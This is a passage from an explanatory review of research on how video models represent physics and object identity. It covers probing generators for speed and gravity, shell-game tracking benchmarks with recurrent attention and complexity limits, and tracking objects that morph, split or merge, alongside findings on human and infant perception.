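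Ghorbani tested whether a video generator's layers hold information that its running estimate doesn't show, but only for human movement, so the question is still open. Ghorbani suggests testing it with the fall rate of a tracked object in a generated video, using the decoded estimate as the baseline. The look-away failures would need a different test, because the network received the complete IntPhys clips, including the frames after a screen had dropped. It could therefore compare what was visible before and after without keeping a state for a hidden object.

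### Speed and gravity at the object's own position

Physical plausibility is a broad label. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed for particular quantities, using simulated clips of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball thrown under varying gravity, 200 of each. They tested larger generators, Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters, CogVideoX-1.5 with 5 billion and Open-Sora 2.0 with 11 billion. The networks received each clip with random noise added, plus its clean first frame. These are the R² scores of linear probes when signal and noise were equally strong:

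| Quantity and place of reading | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, activations at the ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Speed, average of all activations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Speed, input at the ball | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Gravity, activations at the ball | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, average of all activations | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Gravity, input at the ball | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

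The activations at the ball's position make up 1 to 2% of the total, yet gravity is far easier to read from them than from the average of all positions. The generators seem to gather information from the whole clip and store it where the object is. In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, Joseph and colleagues could read a ball's direction from patches all over the frame.

Gravity can be calculated from a ball's position in three successive frames, but not from a single frame. If the ball's heights are 0, 3 and 4, it rises by 3 and then by 1, and the difference of −2 gives the downward acceleration. The clean compressed video shows the ball throughout, so it contains this information, but a linear probe on averaged features can't locate the ball and calculate the differences. As with plausibility, a low probe score on the compressed video doesn't mean that the generator added the information.

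At the heaviest noise level, the noise had about 10,000 times the power of the signal. Linear probes on the input performed at chance, but speed and direction could already be read from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX. The clean first frame doesn't show how a ball will roll, so the models must have combined faint traces of its motion from the noisy frames.

The collisions provide some evidence about time. Activations from before the impact predicted a ball's later speed 80% as well as activations from after it in Wan, and 51 to 57% as well in CogVideoX and Open-Sora. Attention lets every position use the whole clip, including the frames after the impact, so this isn't forecasting. Activations from after the impact predicted the earlier speed 67% as well as activations from before it in Wan, 51% as well in CogVideoX and 10% as well in Open-Sora. The activations thus mainly describe their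 own moment, with some information about the other side of the collision.

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the probes worked on other kinds of scene by changing the background or camera angle, replacing the ball with a can, or adding more balls. They adjusted only the scale and offset of the probes' output, using ten clips of the new scene, and got a median R² of 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora had done well on several quantities in the original scenes, so a high score on those scenes does not guarantee a general representation.

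They also steered the models with probe directions. They took starting noise that normally produced a ball rolling left and pushed the activations towards "right" during the noisiest part of generation. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a text prompt asking for rightward motion. The prompt worked for 30% of starting points in Wan and 4% or fewer in the others. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball.

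This is stronger causal evidence than the steering of V-JEPA 2, because the generated video itself changes, not just a probe's reading. But the intervention used a separate vector for every position in space and time, so it may have supplied a rough layout of where a ball rolling right would be rather than a general code for direction. Adding a single vector everywhere didn't work, and attempts to steer gravity haven't worked either.

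### Stopping a bad video early

If a generator's activations show that a video will look physically wrong, software could stop generating it early to save computing time. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tried this in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*. They first added noise to thousands of videos, made by seven generators and rated by people for physical plausibility, and probed CogVideoX-2B's activations on them. The probe's AUROC reached 0.638, compared with 0.537 for a probe on the noisy input.

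This signal is weak, and part of it seems specific to each generator's style. Probes scored between 0.534 and 0.712 when trained and tested on videos from the same generator, but averaged 0.538 when the training and test videos came from different generators.

Tang and colleagues then trained a slightly larger classifier and used it to choose among four videos as they were being generated, dropping two at the first checkpoint and one at the second. The selected videos scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a benchmark of physical plausibility. Finishing all four and choosing the best with the classifier gave the same score but took 778 seconds instead of 490.

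Using the classifier to choose among the four videos raised the score by 0.025 over choosing at random, which gave 0.490. The ordinary model scored 0.370, but most of the apparent improvement over it can't come from the classifier. A random choice should be no better on average than a single video, so the gap between 0.370 and 0.490 probably reflects differences in how the scores were obtained. The 0.370 is the benchmark's published result, not a new run.

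Using the classifier to steer a video towards a higher plausibility score during generation raised CogVideoX-5B from 0.363 to 0.496, whereas selection alone reached only 0.365. For Wan2.1, steering gave no gain beyond selection.

The study does not compare its results with those from checking the model's running estimate. In the 50-step MDM, Ghorbani predicted which bodies would float above the ground by checking for floating in the estimate a fifth of the way through. This check needed no training, caught 59% of the cases and was right in 80% of its warnings. Even so, stopping early saved at most 10% of the computing time in either version of MDM, compared with checking finished movements and replacing the bad ones. A perfect detector would have saved 7 to 23%.

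### Why V-JEPA leads in some studies and trails in others

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* ranks generators above V-JEPA 2, while Punzo and colleagues rank LTX-Video last when they use an attentive probe. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Wan, CogVideoX, LTX-Video (1.3 to 2 billion parameters) | LTX-Video (mainly 13 billion) |
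| Frames given to LTX-Video | 97 | 16 |
| Main benchmarks | IntPhys, InfLevel | IntPhys 2, MVP |
| Probe | linear, on averaged activations | linear, small neural network, attentive |
| Layers | average of all | best one |

Neither study finds the generators behind V-JEPA with linear probes on IntPhys 2, where the studies overlap most. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* finds the generators about level with the encoders. In Punzo and colleagues' results, LTX-Video is about level with the first V-JEPA and 11 to 13 points ahead of the two later versions. LTX-Video's last place therefore depends on the attentive probe.

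The effect of probe type is clearest on MVP. With a linear probe, LTX-Video was slightly ahead of the first V-JEPA, and both got about half of the pairs right. With a small neural network on the same averaged activations, LTX-Video rose to 68.6% and V-JEPA to 87.7%. V-JEPA's activations evidently contain a lot of information that a linear probe misses, so ranking models only by linear probes can underrate V-JEPA.

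Other choices may put the generator at a disadvantage. Sixteen frames is short for a model that normally produces much longer clips. Averaging also hides information stored at an object's own position, as Kneifl and colleagues found for gravity. An attentive probe could in principle find those positions, but Punzo and colleagues had few IntPhys 2 clips for training. A better comparison would show both kinds of model the same events, at the clip length each was trained on, and probe each model's best layer both at the object's position and across the whole frame.

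## Following one object among identical ones

To tell identical objects apart after they move, a viewer has to follow their paths, because their current positions don't show which is which. The shell game is a simple test of this. Somebody hides a ball under one of three identical cups, swaps the cups several times, and asks the viewer where the ball is.

### Clues in the cups videos

The Perception Test, a benchmark of filmed clips, includes shell games, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% of them correctly. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) checked whether those games require tracking. They found 189 cup games among 3,525 test videos. In some, the cups differed in appearance or were transparent, so a single frame was enough to find the right one. Two clips ended with leftover frames showing the cups already lifted. Removing games with such clues left 107,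 of which 65 had exactly three cups and at least one swap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on the 107 games and 31% on the 65, where guessing would score 33%.

Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, which has 50 rendered cup games and 50 card games. In the card games, the viewer follows a queen among three face-down cards. Each video has five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. After the start, no single frame shows where the target is or which objects are changing places. Each swap takes two seconds, so a model that receives one frame per second gets two frames per swap. They calculate that two is the minimum, because an object that moves more than half the distance to its neighbour between frames could be mistaken for that neighbour.

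### Scores on VET-Bench

Every off-the-shelf model Liu and Lee tested scored close to chance. Most were nearly always right when there were no swaps, so they could register where the ball was hidden, but a single swap lowered accuracy sharply. Even with only two cups, where the viewer only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, the models did little better than chance.

Some newer models no longer fail. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the cups and 96% on the cards, and GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both. On the 107 filmed games, GPT-5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6.1 scored 93%. GPT-6.1 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because it scored 91% on mirrored copies of the filmed games and solved all 56 card games that the researchers had rendered but not released. But the open models scored between 22 and 40% on VET-Bench, a range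 that chance could produce with 50 videos per task.

### Seeing the swaps and combining them

A model can fail because it doesn't see which cups change places, or because it sees each swap but can't combine them. Cohen and Mooney (2025), in *MET-Bench*, separated these causes by showing each swap as one still image and giving the ball's starting position in text. The models could reason in writing before they answered. These are the results for games of ten swaps:

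| Model | Recognises a single swap | Finds the ball, swaps as text | Finds the ball, swaps as images | Images, written out as text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 37% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 95% | 32% | 92% |

These models can recognise every swap and can combine swaps, but they don't do both when working directly from images. Stronger reasoning models do both from images, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 100%. Training on one format doesn't carry over to the other. Reinforcement learning on text games raised a small Gemma model's score on text from 38% to 92% but left its score on images at chance.

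In video, perception is also a source of error. Liu and Lee found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote orderly lists of swaps but often named the wrong cups. It also listed swaps for videos that had none.

Yang and colleagues used a separate program to track the cups in VET-Bench's cup games and draw a number on each one. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B which numbered cup the ball was under just after it was hidden, the system solved every game, because the program could follow that number to the end. When they asked the model about the end of the same numbered video, the system was right in 28% of games, even though the numbers stayed on the cups and the model only had to find the ball's number at the start and look for it in the last frame.

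This system reached 51% on filmed games, partly because the program lost track of cups when hands crossed in front of them. GPT-6.1's score fell from 93% to 71% with the system.

### Four swaps by hand

A swap is a permutation, a rule that says where the object in each position goes. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row, and the ball is under A:

| Swap | Left, middle, right | Ball |
|---|---|---|
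| Start | A, B, C | left |
| 1. Left and middle | B, A, C | middle |
| 2. Middle and right | B, C, A | right |
| 3. Left and middle | C, B, A | right |
| 4. Left and right | A, B, C | left |

The order of the swaps matters, because reversing the first two would leave the ball on the right. The third swap doesn't move the ball, but a viewer can only know this by knowing where the ball was after the second. When the ball is tracked one swap at a time, each step needs the result of the one before it, so the number of steps grows with the number of swaps. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers for all of these steps. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can read that position back and use all its layers again for the next step.

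### What the complexity result covers

Complexity theory makes this argument precise. A transformer of fixed depth corresponds to a circuit in the class TC⁰. These circuits keep a constant depth as the input grows, and their gates can count. Circuits in NC¹ can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Their proof converts any list of swaps of five objects into a video, and mathematicians already knew that computing the combined effect of such a list is NC¹-complete.

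It follows that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five identical objects in videos of every length without intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that this difference is widely believed but unproven. The result also assumes that the network's numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length.

The theorem doesn't cover the three-cup games on which the models failed. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe a constant-depth method for three objects. One way to see why it exists is to number the positions 0, 1 and 2 and let s be the sum of the two positions in a swap. The swap then moves an object from position x to s − x, where only the remainder after division by 3 counts. In the game above, the sums are 1, 3, 1 and 2, and the ball starts at 0, so

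final position = 2 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 0 = 3

which leaves a remainder of 0, the left position. A network can add these terms in any order or all at once, without working out where the ball was in between.

No such formula exists for five objects if the two classes differ, but a network can still save steps by grouping swaps. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 while combining swaps 3 and 4, then combine the two results. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so 5 swaps take three rounds and 50 take six. When Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations, the models learned to group them this way. Some also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements. None seemed to work step by step or to use the constant-depth method, even for three objects. Accuracy was perfect for sequences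 up to about the training length, then fell steeply for longer ones.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps small transformers can track permutations of five objects in a single pass in *Ceiling of a Task*. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 steps, respectively. A network with dozens of layers therefore has more than enough depth to track five swaps of three cups. Depth does limit tracking in long games, but it can't explain why large models fail on VET-Bench.

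### Supervising the steps in between

Training is a more likely explanation. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup games, giving it only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the data its answers were still no better than guesses. This may be because, under the formula, all three final positions remain equally likely if one of the four sums is unknown. A model that has learned to use three of the swaps is therefore right no more often than one that has learned nothing, so training can't build on partial progress.

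Liu and Lee then had a model write down the intermediate positions. Molmo2, an open model, can already output an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it, but it didn't use this ability to answer questions. They fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples that list coordinates before the answer. This took three minutes on one GPU and raised accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%. The remaining errors mostly came from tracks that jumped to an identical neighbour. On the filmed games, Yang and colleagues measured only 33% for this model, so the method depends on tracking that works well in clean, rendered scenes.

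The steps don't have to be written out when the model answers, though. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with the loss

L = −log p(a | video, question) − Σₜ log p(sₜ | video up to t)

where a is the final answer and sₜ is the ball's position at time t. During training the model had to name the position every quarter of a second, but in the test it gave a single token. It solved all 100 VET-Bench games. Ye and colleagues also used more varied training games than Liu and Lee, so the extra supervision may not account for the whole difference.

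### A layer that reads its own past output

This fine-tuned model failed on longer games, which led Ye and colleagues to change how its attention layers work. Normally a layer computes the key and value of an earlier tubelet from its own input x:

k = W_K x, v = W_V x

Whatever the layer works out about one frame is therefore available to the next frame only in a higher layer, so the running result climbs through the network until no layers are left. In RecurrentVLM, as they call their model, each attention layer replaces these keys and values, once a pair of frames is complete, with ones computed from its output z:

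k′ = W_K z, v′ = W_V z

Layer 4 can now combine a new swap with its own previous result, so the number of computation steps grows with the length of the video. Each training step takes 2.5 times as long if the layer recurs once per pair of frames, and about 50 times as long if it recurs at every token.

Qwen3.5-4B's other 24 layers already carry a running state, but each step can only keep or shrink the state's components, and tracking a swap requires reversing one. For example, if a number is +1 when the ball is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, swapping the two cups multiplies it by −1. Allowing negative factors in those layers raised accuracy on MET-Bench games from 92% to 99% with ten swaps, but only from 38% to 49% with 50. Running the whole network twice, which adds depth but no steps over time, gave 42% accuracy with 50 swaps.

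The table compares RecurrentVLM with models that reason in text first. The games with 10 and 50 swaps use MET-Bench's still images, and the others are videos:

| Model | VET-Bench cups, 5 swaps | 10 swaps | 16 swaps | 50 swaps | Tokens per VET-Bench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 34% | 32% | 35% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84% | 99% | 78% | 97% | 608 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96% | 98% | 34% | 40% | 984 |
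| Molmo2 with written tracks | 92% | 34% | 70% | 33% | 368 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 100% | 92% | 37% | 38% | 1 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 99.6% | 91% | 99% | 1 |

RecurrentVLM was trained on at most 8 swaps in videos and 30 in still images, but it scored 84% at 100 swaps, so it has learned a rule that extends beyond its training lengths. A version trained on games with up to five cups and three balls scored at least 87% at 50 swaps, compared with 20 to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results include five-cup games, which the hardness result does cover.

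GPT-6 Sol's two rows show how much written reasoning can improve results without any change to the network. The model scored 97% on 50 swaps, which is impressive because, unlike RecurrentVLM, it had no special training on these games. RecurrentVLM needs only one output token and does better on the 16-swap videos, but its training games came from the same sources as the test games. None of these tests uses filmed cups.

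### Reading the ball's position from the activations

Ye and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the swap and the ball's position, and theirs seem to be the only published probes for the tracked cup. These are the results for the fourth of the eight attention layers, in 50-swap games:

| Model and place of reading | Current swap | Position before it | Position after it |
|---|---|---|---|
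| Fine-tuned, layer's input | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned, layer's output | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| RecurrentVLM, layer's input | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM, after attention | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| RecurrentVLM, layer's output | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The fine-tuned model represents every swap but does not keep track of the ball, so it fails to combine each swap with the ball's previous position. In RecurrentVLM, attention retrieves the previous position, and the new position is almost perfectly readable by the end of the layer. A linear probe could miss a position stored in some other form, but the fine-tuned model's answers after each swap were right only 42% of the time in 100-swap games, which is consistent with the probe results.

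Probing every layer of the fine-tuned model shows that the ball's position is readable early in a game, but the layer where it first appears moves up by one attention layer about every two swaps. After ten swaps, no layers are left. In text, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama works out a box's contents one change at a time across its layers. The fine-tuned model's strategy also uses layers inefficiently, since the eight-layer networks of He and colleagues managed about 110 steps.

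An intervention confirms that RecurrentVLM uses the stored position. Midway through one game, Ye and colleagues replaced the model's recurrent keys and values with those from another game, and 98% of its later answers switched to match the other game. When they replaced only the keys and values from the latest pair of frames, 83% switched. The model therefore mostly carries the ball's position forward instead of looking it up in the frames where the ball was last visible.

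All of these probes used still images of swaps and models trained on the game. Nobody seems to have run them on off-the-shelf models or on video of cups, where failure to detect the swaps may matter more.

RecurrentVLM, which carries the latest state forward, scored 77% overall after fine-tuning on the whole Perception Test, compared with 79% for the ordinary model. It did better on questions about the state after an action but worse on questions about the order of events (70% against 78%), probably because the new keys and values replace part of what the layer would otherwise have kept about earlier frames.

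## Objects that change appearance

In the shell game, the cups look the same, so a viewer has to follow their paths. The opposite problem arises when an object changes appearance, as when a banana turns brown or a cook slices an apple. A model that identifies objects by appearance may lose track of the apple or mistake another red object for it. Following paths works for the banana, but it fails when something interrupts the path, such as a cut in the film, because only appearance can then show which object is which.

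Human vision has to weigh the same two cues, position and appearance. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009), in *Object correspondence across brief occlusion*, give the example of a driver who is following one of three cars and briefly glances away. The driver can then find the right car by where it should be by now or by its white, boxy look. Position is the better cue if several of the cars are white and boxy, and appearance is better if the cars are weaving through traffic.

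### Path and look in human vision

In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system keeps an "object file" for each thing in view. The file holds the object's colour, shape and other features, and is linked to a marker that follows the object's position as it moves. In this theory, only position and movement determine which file an object gets after a gap in viewing, because the visual system must find a file before it can access the contents.

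In one test, letters appear briefly in two boxes and vanish, the empty boxes move, and a letter appears in one of them. People usually name it faster if the same box held that letter before, so the letter seems to have stayed attached to the moving box. Mitroff and Alvarez (2007) used a similar test to compare motion and appearance as cues to which box is which. People showed the advantage when identical boxes moved visibly to their new places, but not when boxes that differed in colour, size and shape jumped there in one step, so that only their appearance identified them.

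Hollingworth and Franconeri point out that this comparison favoured movement, because the moving boxes kept the same appearance while the distinctive boxes did not follow a continuous path. People may also have remembered the letters verbally, separately from the appearance of the boxes. In five experiments with a new design, both path and appearance strongly influenced which object people treated as the same one.

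Later studies also found that an object's appearance matters, though not always. In *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence*, Moore, Stephens and Hein (2010) found that an abrupt change of features could disrupt the advantage even when the object's path was continuous. In *Object files across eye movements*, a change of colour did not disrupt it, which suggests that the visual system can update an object's features when necessary.

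### Noticing a change and counting objects

Infants seem to rely on objects' paths first to tell them apart. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) showed 10-month-olds a toy that came out from one side of a screen and went back, followed by a different toy that did the same on the other side. When the screen was removed to reveal only one toy, the infants showed no surprise, although an adult would expect two. They did expect two objects when identical toys appeared at the outer edges of two separate screens and nothing crossed the gap between them, because a single toy would have had to cross it. By 12 months, infants could also use the difference between a duck and a ball, for example, to infer that there were two objects.

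Xu and Carey suggest that infants start with a general concept of a physical object, whose identity depends on its path, and only later learn which changes each kind of thing can go through. For example, they learn that plants can grow but chairs can't, so a chair of a different size is a different chair.

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, offer another explanation. Removing the screen starts a second event, which the infant has to compare with the first, and this may be harder than following a single event. A later experiment, reviewed in Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, supports this explanation. Infants of nine and a half months noticed a missing block if a transparent panel stood behind the screen, so that the toys were still behind something when the screen came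 down. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, question whether such tasks need object files.

Noticing that an object's features have changed is a different ability from working out how many objects there are. Lin and colleagues report that when a single object changes behind a screen, infants typically detect a new shape from four and a half months, a new pattern from seven and a half and a new colour from eleven and a half. Yet 12-month-olds who had seen two differently patterned cups come out in turn were not surprised to find one cup, or even none. Similarly, a video model's high surprise when a cube turns into a cone shows that the model detects a mismatch, but not whether it represents one object that changed or two objects that swapped places.

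Infants can also use history to distinguish objects. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, 14-month-olds expected two objects that differed only in their features if one had earlier supported the other. Neither object showed any visible sign of that role, so the infants must have remembered it.

### Eleven morphing shapes

Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Objects That Change in Appearance with Phase Synchrony*, built a test in which the look of every object changes while its path stays smooth. Each FeatureTracker video has 32 frames of 32 by 32 pixels. A target starts in a red square, ten distractors move about with it, and the viewer has to decide whether the target or a distractor ends up in a blue square. The colours shift steadily along the spectrum, and the shapes, each within a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, grow or shrink by simple rules. One group of people scored as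 follows, with chance at 50%:

| What changes besides position | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 92% |
| Shape only | 89% |
| Colour only | 86% |
| Nothing | 79% |

The task was easier when more features changed. When only position changes, the video shows eleven identical green squares that can be told apart only by their paths. When colour and shape change too, the target usually looks different from whatever it is passing. People seem to follow movement and use appearance mainly to separate objects that cross. Erratic paths lowered their accuracy, but irregular colour changes didn't. Another group scored only 82% on the kind of video in the first row, so the ranking within this group is more reliable than comparisons between groups.

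Muzellec and colleagues trained several video networks on 100,000 videos with colours from one half of the spectrum. All the networks except two transformers matched or beat people on new videos of the same kind, and did about as well with unfamiliar shapes. When the colours came from the other half of the spectrum, most of the networks fell close to chance, while people scored 84 to 86%. Most of the networks also did worse when colours changed irregularly, which suggests they had learned to follow colour.

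Part of this failure may reflect poor detection more than poor tracking, since a network that has never received a blue object may lack the filters to detect one. The researchers tried training the input layer on the whole spectrum first in two networks. Both improved, though the overall pattern remained.

SAM 2, a general-purpose tracker from Meta, failed almost completely, but this result means less than it seems because success required more than 90% overlap with the true outline. On an object of at most 25 pixels, missing three pixels is enough to fail.

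### Phase as an identity tag

The network that came closest to people on unfamiliar colours uses complex numbers, each of which has a magnitude r and an angle θ, called the phase:

z = r × e^(iθ)

The magnitude can encode how strongly a feature is present, and the phase can encode which object the feature belongs to. If a red object turns blue, the magnitudes for red and blue change, but the phase can stay the same. The network processes one frame at a time and updates a stored state φ and an attention map a:

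φ(t) = W(z(t) + φ(t−1))

a(t) = σ(N(|z(t) + e(t) + φ(t)|))

Here z is the input from the current frame, e is a second running state that helps the network follow the target, W is a table of learned weights and N is a rescaling. The bars denote the magnitude of the sum, which depends on how well the phases agree. Two contributions of magnitude 1 give a sum of magnitude 2 if they have the same phase, 1 if their phases are 120° apart and 0 if they are opposite. Attention can therefore be strong where the input's phase matches the stored one, whatever the object's colour.

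An extra loss teaches the network to use the phases this way:

L = ½ × (⅓ Σ V_g + ⅙ |Σ e^(iθ_g)|²)

Both sums run over three groups: the target, the distractors and the background. V_g measures how much the phases vary within a group, and θ_g is the group's average phase. If everything had the same phase, the second sum would be 3 and the loss 0.75. The loss is 0 only if each group has a single phase and the three phases are 120° apart.

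The phase that marked the target followed it smoothly in videos that the network classified correctly, even past distractors that got in the way, but jumped from object to object in videos that it got wrong. A researcher can therefore use the phase to see when the network lost the target, which they can't tell from its final answer.

Two controls indicate that the phases matter. Accuracy fell when Muzellec and colleagues randomised the phases in every frame, and also when they left out the extra loss. The number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage, because enlarging a real-valued version of the model didn't help.

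But the loss needs the target's true outline in every training frame, so these outlines supplied much of the identity information. The network developed only the consistency over time on its own, since nothing in the loss requires a group to keep its phase from one frame to the next. The experiment shows that a network can store identity separately from appearance, but not whether a model trained only to predict video would do the same.

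### Cutting, hatching and unpacking

The objects in FeatureTracker change gradually and never split, whereas an apple can be cut into several pieces. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a task called Track Any State. A system receives a video and the outline of one object in the first frame. It must outline everything that comes from that object in later frames, and give the time of each transformation, the objects before and after it, and a description.

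The table shows how much the predicted and true outlines overlap, measured as the area inside both divided by the area inside either. SAMURAI is a version of SAM 2 that also uses motion, and TubeletGraph is the researchers' own system.

| System | DAVIS (ordinary objects) | VOST (transforming objects) | VOST, last quarter of each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 85.7% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| SAMURAI | 85.6% | 49.8% | 34.0% |
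| TubeletGraph | 85.6% | 51.0% | 36.9% |

Transformations probably don't account for the whole drop from DAVIS to VOST. VOST's videos also come from wearable cameras and average 22 seconds. On two other datasets of transforming objects, SAM 2.1 scored 71% and 72%.

On VOST, SAM 2.1 mostly loses the parts of an object that no longer look like the original. It marks only 54.5% of the object's area, but more than 70% of the area it marks belongs to the object. A tracker that followed one half of a cut apple and ignored the other would show an extreme form of this pattern. It would mark 50% of the apple's area, and all of the area it marked would belong to the apple.

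TubeletGraph searches for these lost parts. It divides the first frame into regions and has SAM 2.1 track all of them. When a later frame contains a region that the existing tracks mostly miss, it starts a new track. (The "tubelets" in the name are these partial tracks, not the fixed blocks that video transformers use as input.) It treats the new track as part of the original object if the track begins close to where the object could be and has CLIP features that resemble the object's. The first condition relies on the object's path and the second on its kind, since a chrysalis can turn into a butterfly but not into a bird. GPT-4.1 then describes what happened.

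TubeletGraph got only 7 of 108 transformations completely right, with the correct time, objects and description. One reason is that it detects a transformation only when its tracker, SAM 2.1, has lost something, so it would miss any transformation through which SAM 2.1 followed the object perfectly.

Trackers can also make the opposite mistake and switch to a different object that looks similar. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports that, for a later tracker called SAM 3, this failure is the hardest to detect because the current frame alone doesn't reveal it. Such switches are rare in ordinary video, so the researchers built 5,036 training examples with look-alikes. In these examples, the target and the look-alike were equally often the closer match to the reference in position and size.

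All of these systems are trackers, not world models, and TubeletGraph uses hand-designed rules to recover parts. Their results show how difficult the task is, but not what a video predictor represents.

### Assembly as splitting in reverse

TubeletGraph misses the event when two objects merge, because no new region appears. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026) introduces ATLAS, which tracks every object both forward and backward through the video, because an assembly played backward looks like something coming apart.

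Suppose somebody takes a bag of crackers out of a box. Forward tracking starts a new track when the bag appears. Backward tracking starts at the end of the video and follows the bag back to the moments before it came out. If the backward track lies within the outline of the box in those earlier moments, ATLAS infers that the bag came from the box and wasn't carried into view. For an assembly, ATLAS applies the same steps in reverse. A vision-language model then checks each candidate event and corrects its time.

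The researchers tested ATLAS on 97 videos with 158 splits and 144 mergers. The table gives the share of these 302 events that each system got right, with the requirements increasing from left to right:

| System | Time | Time and objects | Time, objects and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with SAM 3 | 65.2% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| TubeletGraph in both directions | 45.4% | 24.5% | 16.2% |
| ATLAS | 57.9% | 42.7% | 36.1% |

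GPT-4.1 is best at detecting when something happens, but in about three quarters of these cases, the combined system fails to outline the right objects. Detecting an event is evidently much easier than tracking the objects involved. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so a newer model might narrow the gap.

Resemblance is a poor way to track objects as they are assembled. In 13 of the events that ATLAS recovered, such as a memory card going into a camera, the match met TubeletGraph's position rule but failed its resemblance rule.

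### When one object becomes several

A cut apple doesn't fit the definition of identity as being one and the same object. If the apple were identical to each of its halves, the halves would be identical to each other, but they are in different places. A researcher can count the larger piece as the apple, count all the pieces together as the apple, or give up identity and record descent, meaning which object each piece came from.

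The VOST scores count all the pieces together. ATLAS records which object each new one came from, but it still needs a rule for which object keeps the existing track. When a bag leaves a box, the box keeps its track and the bag starts a new one. When a piece is added to a puzzle, its track ends and the puzzle's outline grows to include it. Another dataset kept a separate outline for the piece, so Lam and colleagues excluded 20 of its videos. Either convention is reasonable, because the piece is still the same bit of cardboard but is no longer a separate object.

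Xu and Carey give the example of a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly. It is the same animal but not the same caterpillar, so we can't say whether it is "the same" until we specify what kind of thing we mean. A continuous path doesn't settle the question either. A car in a crusher follows an unbroken path, but at some point it stops being a car and becomes a lump of metal and plastic.

Lam and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining a transformation as an event that breaks or creates cohesion, which means holding together as one connected body. In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) proposed cohesion as one of four principles for how people pick out objects, along with boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. Human vision seems sensitive to splitting. *Divide and Conquer* reports that breaking cohesion affects adults' object files, and Cheries reports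 in *Some surprising limits on infants' persisting object representations* that splitting an object in half interferes with infants' ability to track it. But Lam and colleagues' definition excludes changes such as melting and bending, which ATLAS doesn't detect.

Researchers running probing studies would have to make the same choice, because a probe for "same object" needs a label for each half of the apple. The choice also affects what a model needs to store. A phase shared by both halves could mark them as coming from one apple, but it wouldn't distinguish them. To do both, the model would need to store a separate tag for each half as well as a link to the apple.

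### Lawful and impossible change

Shape-constancy tests such as the one in IntPhys count a cube becoming a cone as impossible. A model could pass them by predicting that shapes never change, but it would then show just as much surprise when a rolling pin flattens dough. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) more carefully defines an identity violation as a sudden change in a tracked object, for example in its shape or number, that no plausible physical process explains. Flattening dough is not a violation under this definition.

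Speed alone can't separate possible changes in shape from impossible ones. Popcorn changes shape in a fraction of a second, but a steel cube can't turn into a cone with nothing touching it, even over a minute. A model has to account for what the object is made of and what is acting on it.

A matched test could check for this. A ball of soft clay rolls behind a screen, and in half of the clips a press visibly comes down on that spot. The clay then comes out either round or flat:

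| Event | Clay comes out round | Clay comes out flat |
|---|---|---|
| The press comes down | impossible | possible |
| The press stays up | possible | impossible |

A model that always predicts an unchanged shape would get only one of the two rows right, and so would a model that always predicts flat clay. To get both right, a model has to connect the change with its cause.

### A probe for identity through change

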